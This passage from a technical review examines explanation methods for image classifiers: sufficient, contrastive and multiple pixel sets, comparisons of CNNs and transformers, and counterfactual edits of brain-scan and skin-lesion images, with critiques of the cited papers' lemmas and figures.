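Kelly and Chockler also aim to show that their causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones. Several of their results use a set of contexts, each a way of masking the image. A set of pixels is sufficient in many contexts if revealing it gives the original label in every one of them, and no smaller set inside it does the same. If the contexts cover all possible inputs, these sets are the abductive explanations. On the four-region image, using all partial maskings as both contexts and inputs gives {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} under both definitions. The paper does not contain this example. The following objections are this report's interpretation of how the paper's results apply to it, and Kelly and Chockler do not concede them.

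Lemma 4.2 appears to have its inclusion reversed. As printed, it states that every set sufficient in many contexts lies inside some set sufficient in one context, the fully masked image. But {A, B} is sufficient under all partial maskings, and neither {A} nor {B, C} contains it. The opposite inclusion holds, because a set that keeps the label in many contexts, including the fully masked image, can be trimmed until it is just enough for the fully masked image, as {A, B} can be trimmed to {A}. The proof relies on the idea that a stricter condition leads to a smaller set, but a set generally needs more pixels to meet more conditions.

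Another lemma states that, for any classifier, every set sufficient in many contexts shares a pixel with every contrastive set (the paper calls these "necessary explanations"). This holds for the four-region image if the contexts include all partial maskings. It fails if the only context is the fully masked image, because {A} then meets the sufficiency condition but shares no region with the contrastive set {B, C}. The proof uses a context in which the contrastive set is masked and the sufficient set is visible, so the lemma should require such a context.

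Lemma 4.7, which states that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sets sufficient in one context, is false for the original image. Its contrastive explanations are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, while its sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. These contrastive explanations correspond instead to Kelly and Chockler's necessary explanations. The lemma is true if one starts from the fully masked image and looks for the minimal sets of regions to reveal to produce the label "ladybird", which are {A} and {B, C}.

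They also write that necessary explanations have no natural extension to many contexts. The logical definition seems to provide one, because it requires at least one alteration to change the label, while sufficiency requires that none does. Under that extension, a set would count as contrastive if any of several fillings changed the label, and duality would still hold for the corresponding abductive explanations.

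Kelly and Chockler argue that deciding whether a given set is an exact explanation is co-NP-complete for contrastive sets, complete sets and sets sufficient in many contexts. Chockler and colleagues had already shown this for sufficient sets. A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case.

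With one filling, a single run of the classifier on {A} can show that {A, B} is not a minimal sufficient set. With many contexts, the smaller set has to keep the label in all of them. Under all partial maskings, using {A, B} to show that {A, B, D} is not minimal takes four images, because C and D can each be visible or masked. With 1,000 free pixels, it would take 2^1,000 images. Kelly and Chockler's proof of membership in co-NP needs this check to be quick, so it works if the contexts are few enough to list, but not for all partial maskings. Their argument that the many-context problem is at least as hard as the one-context problem does not depend on the check.

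The exact problem is hard for both approaches. Kelly and Chockler contrast their algorithm with logic-based methods, which scale poorly, but theirs is fast because it approximates. They intend it to approximate complete sets that are sufficient under all partial maskings, yet each step runs the classifier on only two images. When it returns {A, B} on the four-region image, it has run the classifier with only A and B visible, and the result for the whole image is known. A proof would also need the results for A and B with C and for A and B with D, which it has not tested. FAME also gives up exact minimality to save time, but it still proves that the label holds for every change in its range.

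### What a proof adds and what it costs

A proof within ε covers every combination of small changes to the pixels outside the set, while a test with one filling covers a single large change. In a digit image with ε = 0.05, a white pixel can darken only from 1 to 0.95, while a black filling sets it to 0. A proved set may therefore lose the label when shown alone on a blank background, and a set that keeps the label there may still lose it under some change within ε.

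To measure how often the second case occurs, Bassan and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset and checked whether sets from two faster methods guaranteed the label within ε. The sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues passed for 22% of the MNIST images, 6% of the GTSRB images and none of the CIFAR-10 images. Sets from Anchors, a tool that samples altered inputs to find features that nearly always keep the prediction, passed for 25%, 17% and 3%. Sets from these faster methods therefore can't be assumed to guarantee the label without a proof. Carter and colleagues' subsets only have to pass a test with one filling, so a subset can fail this check and still meet their definition.

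The small range largely avoids unnatural images, since every image it covers looks almost the same as the original. But the proof must hold for even the worst pattern of slight changes, including adversarial noise that would hardly ever occur in a photograph. A pixel can therefore belong to a proved set because changing it would help such noise change the label, even if the pixel contains little evidence for the label. The explanation then reflects the network's weakness to noise as much as what the network recognises.

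Wu and colleagues note that if no change within ε can alter an image's label, the explanation is the empty set, and a larger ε is needed to get a meaningful one. An empty set does not mean that the network ignores the image, because the result covers only small changes to each pixel. A larger ε makes the guarantee stronger, but it also loosens the verifier's bounds and can require fixing more pixels, possibly most of the image.

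A proof is most useful where rare failures matter, as in the aircraft-taxiing system on which Wu and colleagues tested VeriX. If the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can inspect the exact input that changes the output. A filling test is more practical for large classifiers, and it tests more directly what the network can recognise from part of a photograph. In principle, a verifier could test this too. Blending each pixel with a filling is a linear operation, so the mask values could serve as the network's inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. A successful proof would then cover every partial masking with that filling, including {A} with D visible. The proof would be difficult because each free pixel could change all the way from its original value to the filling, a far wider range than those in which FAME already struggled with ResNet-2B.

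## Several sufficient sets in one image, and comparisons between classifiers

A proof or a masking test can show that one set of pixels is enough for a label, but other sets may also be enough. A photograph of a bird may show its head, a patterned wing and its tail, and a classifier may need only one of them. In the four-region image, {A} and {B, C} are both sufficient and have no region in common.

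Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, work out how many sufficient sets an image could have. Each set is minimal, so none contains another. By Sperner's theorem, an image of n pixels therefore has at most as many sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of its pixels. An entirely green image reaches this limit if the classifier only checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, since any half is then a sufficient set. The limit is six sets for an image divided into four regions and about 63 trillion for a grid of 49 patches. Tools therefore look for a few sets that clearly differ from each other.

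### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. They accept a set of patches S if

f(S) ≥ 0.9 · f(P), and no smaller set inside S reaches that value,

where f is the confidence in the original label and P is the whole image.

To find several such sets, they use a beam search, which develops a fixed number of candidates, w, side by side:

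1. Take the w patches with the highest scores on a saliency map, and treat each as a separate candidate.
2. Enlarge each candidate in 15 ways, each time adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches that it lacks.
3. Run the classifier on all the enlarged candidates and keep the w with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates reach the 90% threshold.

A wider beam is less likely to discard a candidate that starts weakly but would later succeed. Like ReX, the search never removes pixels that have become redundant, so its sets may not be minimal.

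Shitole and colleagues ran the search for VGGNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. When they instead chose patches using Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method related to Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the photographs.

The number of sets per photograph is less certain because the paper's figures conflict. For the widest beam, the paper reports an average of 1.87 sets if they may not share a patch and 4.51 if any two may share one. But it also reports that, without sharing, 79% of photographs have one set, 15% have two and 3% have three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2. Chockler and colleagues later ran the same tool on VGG19, a network of the same family, and found exactly one set in 83% of 3,923 photographs.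 Most photographs therefore probably have only one set under the 90% rule if sets may not overlap.

A structured attention graph shows three sets for one image, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each set is a node at the top of the graph. The nodes below it show what remains after removing one patch, along with the classifier's confidence, and the graph continues downwards until the confidence falls below 40%. In one example, VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". Its confidence was over 83% with a coastal fence and the fence's reflection visible, and 52% with the fence alone, but the reflection alone was not enough.

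In a test of the graphs, sixty students each saw ten photographs, with two partly hidden versions of each, and tried to choose the version in which the network would be more confident of the original label. One group had the graphs, and the other two had saliency maps from I-GOS or Grad-CAM. The students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the saliency maps apparently did not help.

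However, the task suited the graphs, because each node gives the network's confidence with certain patches hidden, which is close to what the students had to predict. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the nodes that shared patches with it. Another 40 students used reduced versions and did significantly worse when either the highlighting or the lower nodes were removed, although the graph without highlighting still gave better results than either saliency map. The photographs also had several explanations each, and a single map is least informative for such images. The study is good evidence that people can use several sets to predict the effect of hiding part of an image. It doesn't show whether the graphs would help with a different task, such as recognising an unreliable classifier.

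### Searching the responsibility map in several places

ReX extracts one sufficient set from the highest-scoring pixels of its responsibility map. MultEX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built on it, searches the same map in different places:

1. Place a circle at random on the image and mask everything outside it.
2. If the classifier gives the original label, discard the unneeded pixels by applying ReX's extraction rule inside the circle.
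3. If it gives another label, enlarge the circle. If several enlargements fail, move the circle to a neighbouring position, favouring higher average responsibility, and return it to its original size.
4. Repeat from other random positions, then keep the largest collection of sets in which no two overlap by more than the user allows.

Moving towards higher responsibility leads the circle to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one on the map. MultEX measures overlap with the Dice coefficient,

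2 · (number of shared pixels) / (pixels in the first set + pixels in the second set),

which is 0 for sets with no common pixel and 1 for identical sets. A circle is a poor shape for finding a set whose parts lie far apart, and Chockler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In a preliminary test, MultEX did find a set with separate parts of a bus on either side of a man standing in front of it.

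In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket", MultEX found three sufficient sets. Two include part of the racket, and the network's confidence in the label is about 0.23 for each. The third shows part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have no reason to suspect that part of the shorts is also sufficient for the label.

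The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs with at least two non-overlapping sets, calculated from Chockler and colleagues' counts. SAG is the structured attention graph tool. In the first column, the original label only has to rank first. In the second, MultEX's sets must also reach 90% of the original confidence. In the third, SAG's sets must reach 90% of the original confidence, but the original label doesn't have to rank first.

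| Network | MultEX, label only | MultEX, label and 90% | SAG, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% | 10% |

The paper's claim that MultEX consistently finds more sets is therefore too strong. With the 90% condition, it finds more on ResNet50 but fewer on the other two networks. One possible reason is that ReX's map ranks pixels by how much they help to keep the label, and these may not be the pixels that restore confidence. The fillings may also matter, since Kelly and colleagues describe SAG as using blur, whereas ReX uses a constant. Shitole and colleagues found that blur allowed smaller sets than zeros did, and more sets can fit in an image when they are smaller.

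MultEX's sets averaged about 8% of the image and SAG's about 14%. MultEX's figure seems to come from sets without a confidence condition, so the difference may partly reflect an easier requirement. MultEX took about 15 seconds per image and SAG about 10, but MultEX needs only the classifier's outputs, while SAG also needs gradients.

### From the sets in one image to a whole class

A set of pixels explains a classifier's decision about one photograph, but a list of these sets for a thousand photographs would be hard to read. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Kunal Rathore and Prasad Tadepalli combine such sets into rules about the parts of an object. For two of their datasets, people first mark parts such as head, wing and beak on 15% of the photographs in each class. For each remaining photograph, the system finds a similar-looking marked one, compares features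 from several layers of a neural network, and transfers the part names to the matching superpixels.

A beam search then finds sufficient sets of superpixels, which the system rewrites as lists of parts, such as {head, wing, beak}. The system chooses the list that fits the most photographs of the class, sets those photographs aside, and repeats the process with the rest. The result is a rule that lists alternatives, such as "head, wing and beak, or else head and tail". Rathore and Tadepalli derive these rules from 70% of the photographs and count how many of the other 30% they cover.

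The transferred part names were correct for 84% of superpixels on average over 158 classes. If errors were independent, a list of three superpixels would have all its names correct about 60% of the time. A version that also recorded positions, such as "head above body", covered more photographs of birds and cars but fewer from ImageNet.

A rule covers a photograph if one of the photograph's sufficient sets translates into the part names in the rule. The sufficient pixels could contain a distinctive pattern that disappears when the system replaces them with the word "wing", so a rule that lists head, wing and beak does not mean that any head, wing and beak would be enough for the class. Rathore and Tadepalli note that the same rule may hold for several classes, so a rule for one species may describe birds in general.

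*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes a related approach with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. It examines five models to see whether a few explanations can cover most of the images on which a model behaves the same way.

### Confidence or rank as the stopping rule

SAG and MultEX define sufficiency differently. SAG requires a set to keep 90% of the original confidence but does not check which label ranks first. If the original confidence is 0.40, a set passes at 0.36, even if another class gets 0.50. Another class cannot rank first when the original confidence is above about 0.56, because 90% of it is then more than half of the total score.

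Chockler and colleagues tested this with ResNet50. At the 90% threshold, the original label ranked first for 94% of SAG's sets on ImageNet, 84% on VOC2012 and 86% on ECSSD. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, to imitate MultEX's lack of a confidence requirement, the ImageNet figure fell to 2%, and for one set the original label ranked around 831st out of a thousand. The 1% result shows that SAG's rule needs a high threshold, but it is little evidence about how the tool performs at the threshold its developers use. The better argument against SAG is that 6% to 16% of its sets had a different top label even at the normal 90% threshold.

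MultEX's default rule has the opposite weakness, because it can accept a set that the classifier labels with very low confidence. With a thousand classes, a label can rank first with a confidence barely above 0.001, and Kelly and Chockler's washbasin set kept its label with a confidence of only 0.04. Such a set is enough to produce the label, but it contains little of what made the classifier confident.

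Requiring both the label and a minimum confidence, as δ-confidence does, avoids both problems, but the user still has to choose the minimum. That choice can change the conclusion, so a count of sufficient sets means little without the rule that produced it. With the label-only rule, ConvNeXt-Large resembles ResNet50 in that nearly every photograph has several sets. With a 90% minimum, it is closer to the vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt can label an image from few pixels but needs many to be confident.

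### Networks that combine parts and networks that accept alternatives

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used SAG's search to compare how networks respond when parts of an image are missing. They call a network compositional if it combines evidence from many patches and loses only a little confidence when one is removed. They call it disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for high confidence, but removing a patch from the set it is shown lowers that confidence a lot.

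They searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the 90% rule and a blurred filling, allowing sets to overlap. Then they removed patches from each set, one at a time, and counted the smaller sets for which the classifier kept at least half of its original confidence. A distilled network is trained to imitate another network, here a convolutional one.

| Network | Type | Sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets above half |
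|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | ResNet50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | newer convolutional | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

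By this measure, ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers are compositional, while the older convolutional networks and the distilled transformer are more disjunctive. The number of explanations is between 7 and 13 for every network tested. Chockler and colleagues cite this study as evidence that SAG may find thousands of explanations for one image, but those thousands are the smaller sets in the last column, which by definition do not reach the 90% threshold.

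The last column is hard to interpret because the number of smaller sets inside a set grows quickly with its size. A set of six patches contains 62 smaller non-empty sets, a set of eight contains 254 and a set of twelve contains 4,094. If each smaller set counts once, nine sets of eight patches can produce at most about 2,300, so Swin-T's average of 7,268 must depend heavily on images with much larger sets. The share of smaller sets that stay above half would be a fairer measure than their number.

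One comparison largely avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of a ConvNeXt with smaller filters, one with layer normalisation, as in the original design, and one with batch normalisation. Both methods rescale the network's internal values, but layer normalisation rescales many feature channels together, while batch normalisation treats each channel separately. Both versions had 9.31 sets per image with about 6.5 patches each, but the number of smaller sets fell from 3,090 with layer normalisation to 673 with batch normalisation. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.3% and 80.8%. A similar change to Swin-T reduced its count from 4,276 to 943. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the answer, and their measurements of each network's last block fit this explanation.

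The broader contrast is weaker when hidden patches are filled with grey instead of blur. Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T therefore had about six times as many smaller sets as ResNet50 with grey, compared with 24 times as many with blur. Its sufficient sets also became smaller than ResNet50's, at 6.99 patches against 7.65. Blur leaves some information in every hidden patch, so classifiers that seem to combine visible patches may partly be using the blurred ones.

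Jiang and colleagues also tested whether one network's evidence works for another, by making saliency maps with one network and using them for the insertion test on a second. VGG19's maps gave ConvNeXt-T an insertion score of 0.82, but ConvNeXt-T's maps gave VGG19 only 0.65. They conclude that older networks use fewer features, mostly ones that newer networks use too. The gap could also arise because VGG19 handles partly hidden images less well. They scale the scores by each network's confidence on the whole image and on a fully blurred one, but this doesn't correct for how the network handles the images in between.

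### Set sizes in fifteen classifiers

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare fifteen classifiers, three from each of five families. Of the 1,000 ImageNet images, 500 had known correct labels, and the last three columns below come from those. EVA is a family of large vision transformers, and Inception is an older convolutional family that applies filters of several sizes side by side.

| Classifier | Average set | Label correct | Label wrong | Accuracy |
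|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 81.4% |

Sets for wrong labels were larger in all fifteen networks. After allowing for differences in accuracy, Kelly and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.4%. They must mean percentage points of image area, because their columns for correct and wrong labels differ by 2.5 points on average. This makes the sets for wrong labels about a fifth larger. They suggest using set size as a warning sign for individual images, though they admit that the difference may be too small to matter in practice. Harder images may also need larger sets whether or not the network labels them correctly.

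The sets overlapped little between families. For the most accurate network of each family, the average Dice coefficient ranged from 0.14, between EVA Giant and an Inception network, to 0.30, between ConvNeXt and ViT Large. The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. The average set covers 5.4% of an image for EVA Giant and 23% for Inception V4. Two sets of those sizes would score about 0.09 if placed at random, and at most 0.38 if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger. The measured 0.14 is still low, but less so than it would be if the maximum were 1.

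Kelly and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so they did not measure how much ReX's sets vary between seeds for the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues measured this variation for their own method, which optimises a mask to preserve the network's output. The overlap between two masks, calculated as their shared area divided by their combined area, was about 0.6 between different seeds for one network, but only 0.13 between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny (Dice coefficients of roughly 0.75 and 0.23). For that method at least, random variation cannot explain most of the difference between networks. ReX's sets might vary more or less than these masks.

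Two networks can rely on the same evidence even when ReX reliably finds their sufficient sets in different places. Suppose both networks can classify a seashell from either end alone, but ReX assigns slightly more responsibility to the left end for one network and to the right end for the other. It then reports two sets that don't overlap, although either set would be sufficient for both networks. Running each network on the others' sets would reveal this. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with saliency maps.

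### Overfitting or tolerance of masked images

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting in large networks, and they worry about using such networks in medicine or autonomous navigation. Their other explanation is that ReX can return a small set only if the network still gives the original label when almost all of the image is filling. A network that classifies masked images poorly will need more pixels, even if it uses the same features in an ordinary photograph.

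The accuracy figures give little support to overfitting in the usual sense as an explanation for small sets, because EVA Giant and the ConvNeXt networks have small sets and are more accurate than the Inception networks. The networks with small sets could still be prone to overinterpretation, which need not lower test accuracy. For EVA in particular, tolerance of masking is a plausible alternative explanation, since its developers pretrained it on partly masked images.

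Researchers could distinguish the explanations by training the same architecture with and without masked images, as Jain and colleagues did with ResNet-50, and comparing the sizes of the sufficient sets. If masked training shrank the sets but didn't change accuracy on whole photographs or altered backgrounds, tolerance would be the better explanation. Researchers could also show each network random patches the same size as its sufficient sets. A generally tolerant network should keep the label on many of them, while a network that depends on a few peculiar cues should usually lose it.

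If a network has overfitted, it should need fewer pixels to classify its training photographs than to classify similar new ones. Kelly and colleagues used only validation and test images, so we can't tell from their results whether it does. It would also help to mask each small set in the full photograph and count how often the network still gives the same label, as it did for the tandem.

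## Brain scans and skin lesions: changing a diagnosis with borrowed pixels

Sufficient and complete sets explain a label by the pixels that support it. This suits the label "tumour", because a tumour has a location in the scan. It is less clear which pixels support "no tumour". The empty set may be sufficient for that label, and because masking only removes content, it doesn't show what would have made the classifier report a tumour. Saliency maps have the same difficulty. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), the maps for images in which the model found no nodule highlighted only the corners and the border.

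*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, by David Kelly, Tom Yaacov and colleagues, instead examines what would have to change for the classifier to label an image as diseased. Their method edits a small part of an image labelled healthy until the label changes. The new pixel values come from the sufficient or complete set of another patient's image.

### What counts as an explanation of "no tumour"

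Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition of an explanation used for "tumour" also works for "no tumour". In their framework, an explanation is a group of pixels with particular values, and two probabilities measure how good it is. The first, β, is the probability that an image gets the label once those pixels have those values. The second, α, is the probability, among images with both those values and the label, that at least one of the pixels belongs to a cause of the label. A cause is a minimal group of pixels whose alteration would change the label.

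Rare conditions cause a problem here. Suppose one scan in a thousand is labelled "tumour". Setting a single pixel to a value common in healthy scans leaves about 999 in a thousand labelled "no tumour", so β is about 0.999. α can be high too, because changing that pixel along with suitable others would produce an image the classifier labels "tumour". One pixel would then count as a good explanation, although it gives no real reason to think the brain is healthy.

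Chockler and Halpern therefore take the probabilities from scans of patients with suspected tumours, and require α and β to be very close to 1. If 30% of those scans were labelled "tumour", β for the single pixel would be only about 0.7. To bring β close to 1, the explanation would have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each.

A radiologist would usually give a shorter explanation, pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why they are harmless. Chockler and Halpern can imitate this by accepting a lower β, or by considering only images where every other region is a neutral colour. But lowering β weakens the requirement that dealt with rare conditions, so the user must choose between ruling out a tumour everywhere and explaining a few doubtful places. Their grid of dark patches, described earlier, avoids this choice but depends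 on tumours looking light in these scans. A similar grid could not explain why a photograph contains no cat, because cats come in many colours.

Chockler and Halpern left the implementation to later work. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) describes a tool called nito, which computes a template from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. Because nito computes the template in advance, the template alone cannot show how close a patient's scan came to being labelled "tumour", whereas an edited version of that scan gives at least some indication.

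### How the method edits an image

Before any editing, ReX finds a sufficient or complete set for each training image that the classifier labels diseased, and the method stores these sets. For a new image labelled healthy, it then works as follows:

1. Find the stored diseased image that is nearest to the new one. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues use the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
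2. Take the pixel values in that image's stored set, remove duplicates and sort them into a list.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image, at the position that the stored set occupies in its own image. A user can choose another position.
4. Move the pixels inside the rectangle slightly towards the nearest values in the list, and run the classifier. If the label stays the same, move them further.
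5. If the image reaches a set distance from the original and the label still hasn't changed, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes to diseased, smooth the outline of the edited area and return the image. If no rectangle works, return nothing.

The stated running time allows roughly one run of the classifier for each pair of rectangle and listed value, which suggests that each step moves the pixels one place along the list. If the list were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of brightness 0.45 would change to 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.8.

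The list contains the values of the tumour pixels but not their positions, so differently shaped sets of pixels with the same values would produce the same list. The method therefore tests whether the classifier responds to tumour-like brightness in a certain place, and the pixels it changes may not form the shape of a tumour. The printed algorithm also smooths the image after the last run of the classifier, which could undo the change of label.

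Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues avoid generative models because a generated image may reflect what the generator has learned about disease rather than what the classifier responds to. The same concern applies to generated fillings and to CLEAR Image's healthy segments. With borrowed values, every edit comes from a particular patient's image. The method is also deterministic once the sets are stored, although ReX's random starting cuts can affect which pixels the sets contain.

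Any similar brightening of the same rectangle might change the label, whether or not the values came from a sufficient set. Repeating the edit with values from outside the stored set and comparing how large a change each version needs would show whether ReX's sets contribute to the effect.

### Results on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images

The brain scans are magnetic resonance image slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Their classifier is a ResNet50 that other researchers had already trained. The skin images show malignant and benign lesions and come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive. Their classifier is based on VGG. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues tested every image that the classifiers labelled negative, including those with a missed tumour or malignant lesion, because a clinician asking for an explanation would not yet know which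 labels were wrong.

An edit counts as a success if it changes the label and stays within a given distance of the original. Two of the distance measures are meant to reflect visible differences. LPIPS compares the internal features that a trained network computes from the two images, and SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues subtract SSIM from 1, so that 0 means no difference on either measure. These are the results with complete sets:

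| Images | Number tested | Success rate | LPIPS limit | 1 − SSIM limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 560 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin images | 277 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The method was less successful on the skin images even though the LPIPS limit was almost twice as high. The limits are also hard to judge by eye. To set the maximum distance they would report, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images in a dataset and chose the value that only 1% of pairs exceed. This maximum is generous, since an edited scan could fall within it and still differ from the original more than most patients' scans differ from each other.

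They compared the method with two generative ones. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) trains one generator to turn images of the first class into images of the second, and another to do the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back should restore the original, and the training objective also includes a term that depends on the classifier's output. The other method, MoPaDi, uses a diffusion model.

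Both generative methods often changed the label, but their images were further from the originals. On the brain scans, none of GANterfactual's images was within the outer limit when distance was measured directly from pixel values. Its images were also far more similar to each other than the originals were to each other, so the generator may have learned one alteration that worked for every patient. On the skin images, the generative methods succeeded more often than the borrowed values when larger changes were allowed.

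The comparison favours borrowed values in two ways. An edit inside a small rectangle leaves the rest of the image untouched, while a generator redraws the whole image, which adds a little to the measured distance everywhere. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues also trained both generators with default settings on fairly small datasets. GANterfactual's distances on the brain scans are so large that its training may have failed there. The results are good evidence that the new method makes smaller changes when few images are available, but not that generators would do as badly with more data and better settings.

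### Sufficient sets, complete sets and pasted patches

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues ran the method with both kinds of set, and complete sets gave the best results at small distances on both datasets. They note that complete sets are generally larger and contain more information. A larger set probably supplies more distinct values, so a healthy pixel can more often take a suitable value with only a small change.

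They also tried pasting the stored set into the healthy-labelled image. In their examples, this changed the label but replaced much of the original image, including the entire lesion in the skin images. On the skin images, pasting complete sets worked better than gradual editing once larger changes were allowed.

Pasting a set of either kind doesn't guarantee a new label, because ReX never tested it against another patient's image.

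### Whether ReX's sets lie on the tumours

The method can borrow only values that ReX has selected, so its results depend partly on whether ReX selects the tumour. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the same collection of brain scans, apparently with the same classifier. The researchers left out the slices without a tumour because they had no clear definition of an explanation for those. The classifier had missed the tumour in 118 of the other 1,370 slices, which left 1,252 for the test.

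Blake and colleagues compared each tool's pixel set with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, using the Dice coefficient and a penalised version that also takes distance and size into account:

penalised Dice = (d + r + Dice) / 3.

d is 1 when the centres of the set and the outline coincide, and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The paper's text describes d the other way round, but its formula gives these values. r is the smaller area divided by the larger. If a set has several separate regions, the score is the average of the regions' scores. The table shows the average results.

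| Tool | Separate areas | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

ReX was best on every measure, though a Dice score of 0.42 is still a rather poor match. The penalised score can also be misleading. A set of the right size that misses the tumour completely, with its centre a tenth of the maximum distance away, scores (0.9 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.63, which is above ReX's average. Blake and colleagues say the measure needs clinical validation. The results of ReX and Grad-CAM also varied widely between slices. *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, describes the two tools as comparable.

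Some of the failures have identifiable causes. RISE tended to highlight the front of the head because its random masks, which were the same for every image, almost never covered that area. LIME filled hidden segments with their own average brightness, which barely alters such uniform images. ReX sometimes cut through a tumour because it searched inside a box and stopped once the box contained enough to produce the label. Blake and colleagues found that the classifier treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. A set that includes an eye may therefore correctly explain the classifier's decision even though it lowers the score, as with the doctor's marks on the chest X-rays.

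The explanations also depend on the filling. *3D ReX* describes a network trained to recognise strokes from the scans of 1,236 people. When the filling was 0, the explanations lay close to the damaged tissue. With patches from a healthy brain they pointed to other regions, and with the average brightness of the stroke scans they showed nothing interpretable. *3D ReX* suggests that the network may rely on a complex set of brain regions. Or it may have partly learned to tell two data collections apart, since the stroke scans came from one and the healthy scans from another. Either way, a different filling could change the values the editing method borrows.

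### Auditing a classifier and advising a patient

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues do not require their edited images to look medically plausible. They present the method as a way to audit a classifier. If a small change that looks nothing like disease produces the label "tumour", the classifier has a weakness. A generator that makes every edit look realistic could hide that weakness.

Adversarial examples also involve small changes, and *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that such changes, even when minimal, may explain nothing to a person. Borrowed values are easier to interpret than adversarial noise because the edit has a definite place and a visible direction, such as brighter or darker. But an engineer can't tell from one edited scan what to repair. An audit that tested a specific suspicion on many images would be more informative. For example, an engineer who had read about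 the eyeballs could place the rectangle over an eye in each healthy scan and count how often the label became "tumour".

A clinician instead wants to know whether this patient has a tumour. The edited image doesn't answer that question, because an edit can change the label both for healthy patients and for patients whose tumour the classifier missed. By default, the edit's position comes from another patient's image, so a doctor who took it for a suspicious spot might look in the wrong place.

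The method might still help clinicians if scans with missed tumours needed smaller edits than healthy scans. A small edit could then be a sign that a negative result is doubtful. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues report the two groups together, but the radiologist's outlines for the brain scans could be used to separate them.

Reviews disagree about how much counterfactual images can help with treatment. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests that they may help clinicians prioritise personalised treatments when the changes are biologically meaningful, and describes producing realistic images as the main difficulty. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* states that such images probe the model's decision boundary and do not predict the effect of a treatment. The second view applies better to borrowed pixels, because the method changes the classifier's input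 and does not model how a disease develops or responds to drugs.

### Tests with clinicians and other users

None of these studies reports testing ReX's sets or the borrowed-pixel images with clinicians. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing. Blake and colleagues used a radiologist's outlines partly because clinicians have little time and partly because people may use an explanation to confirm what they already believe. *3D ReX* shows individual examples and calls for user studies.

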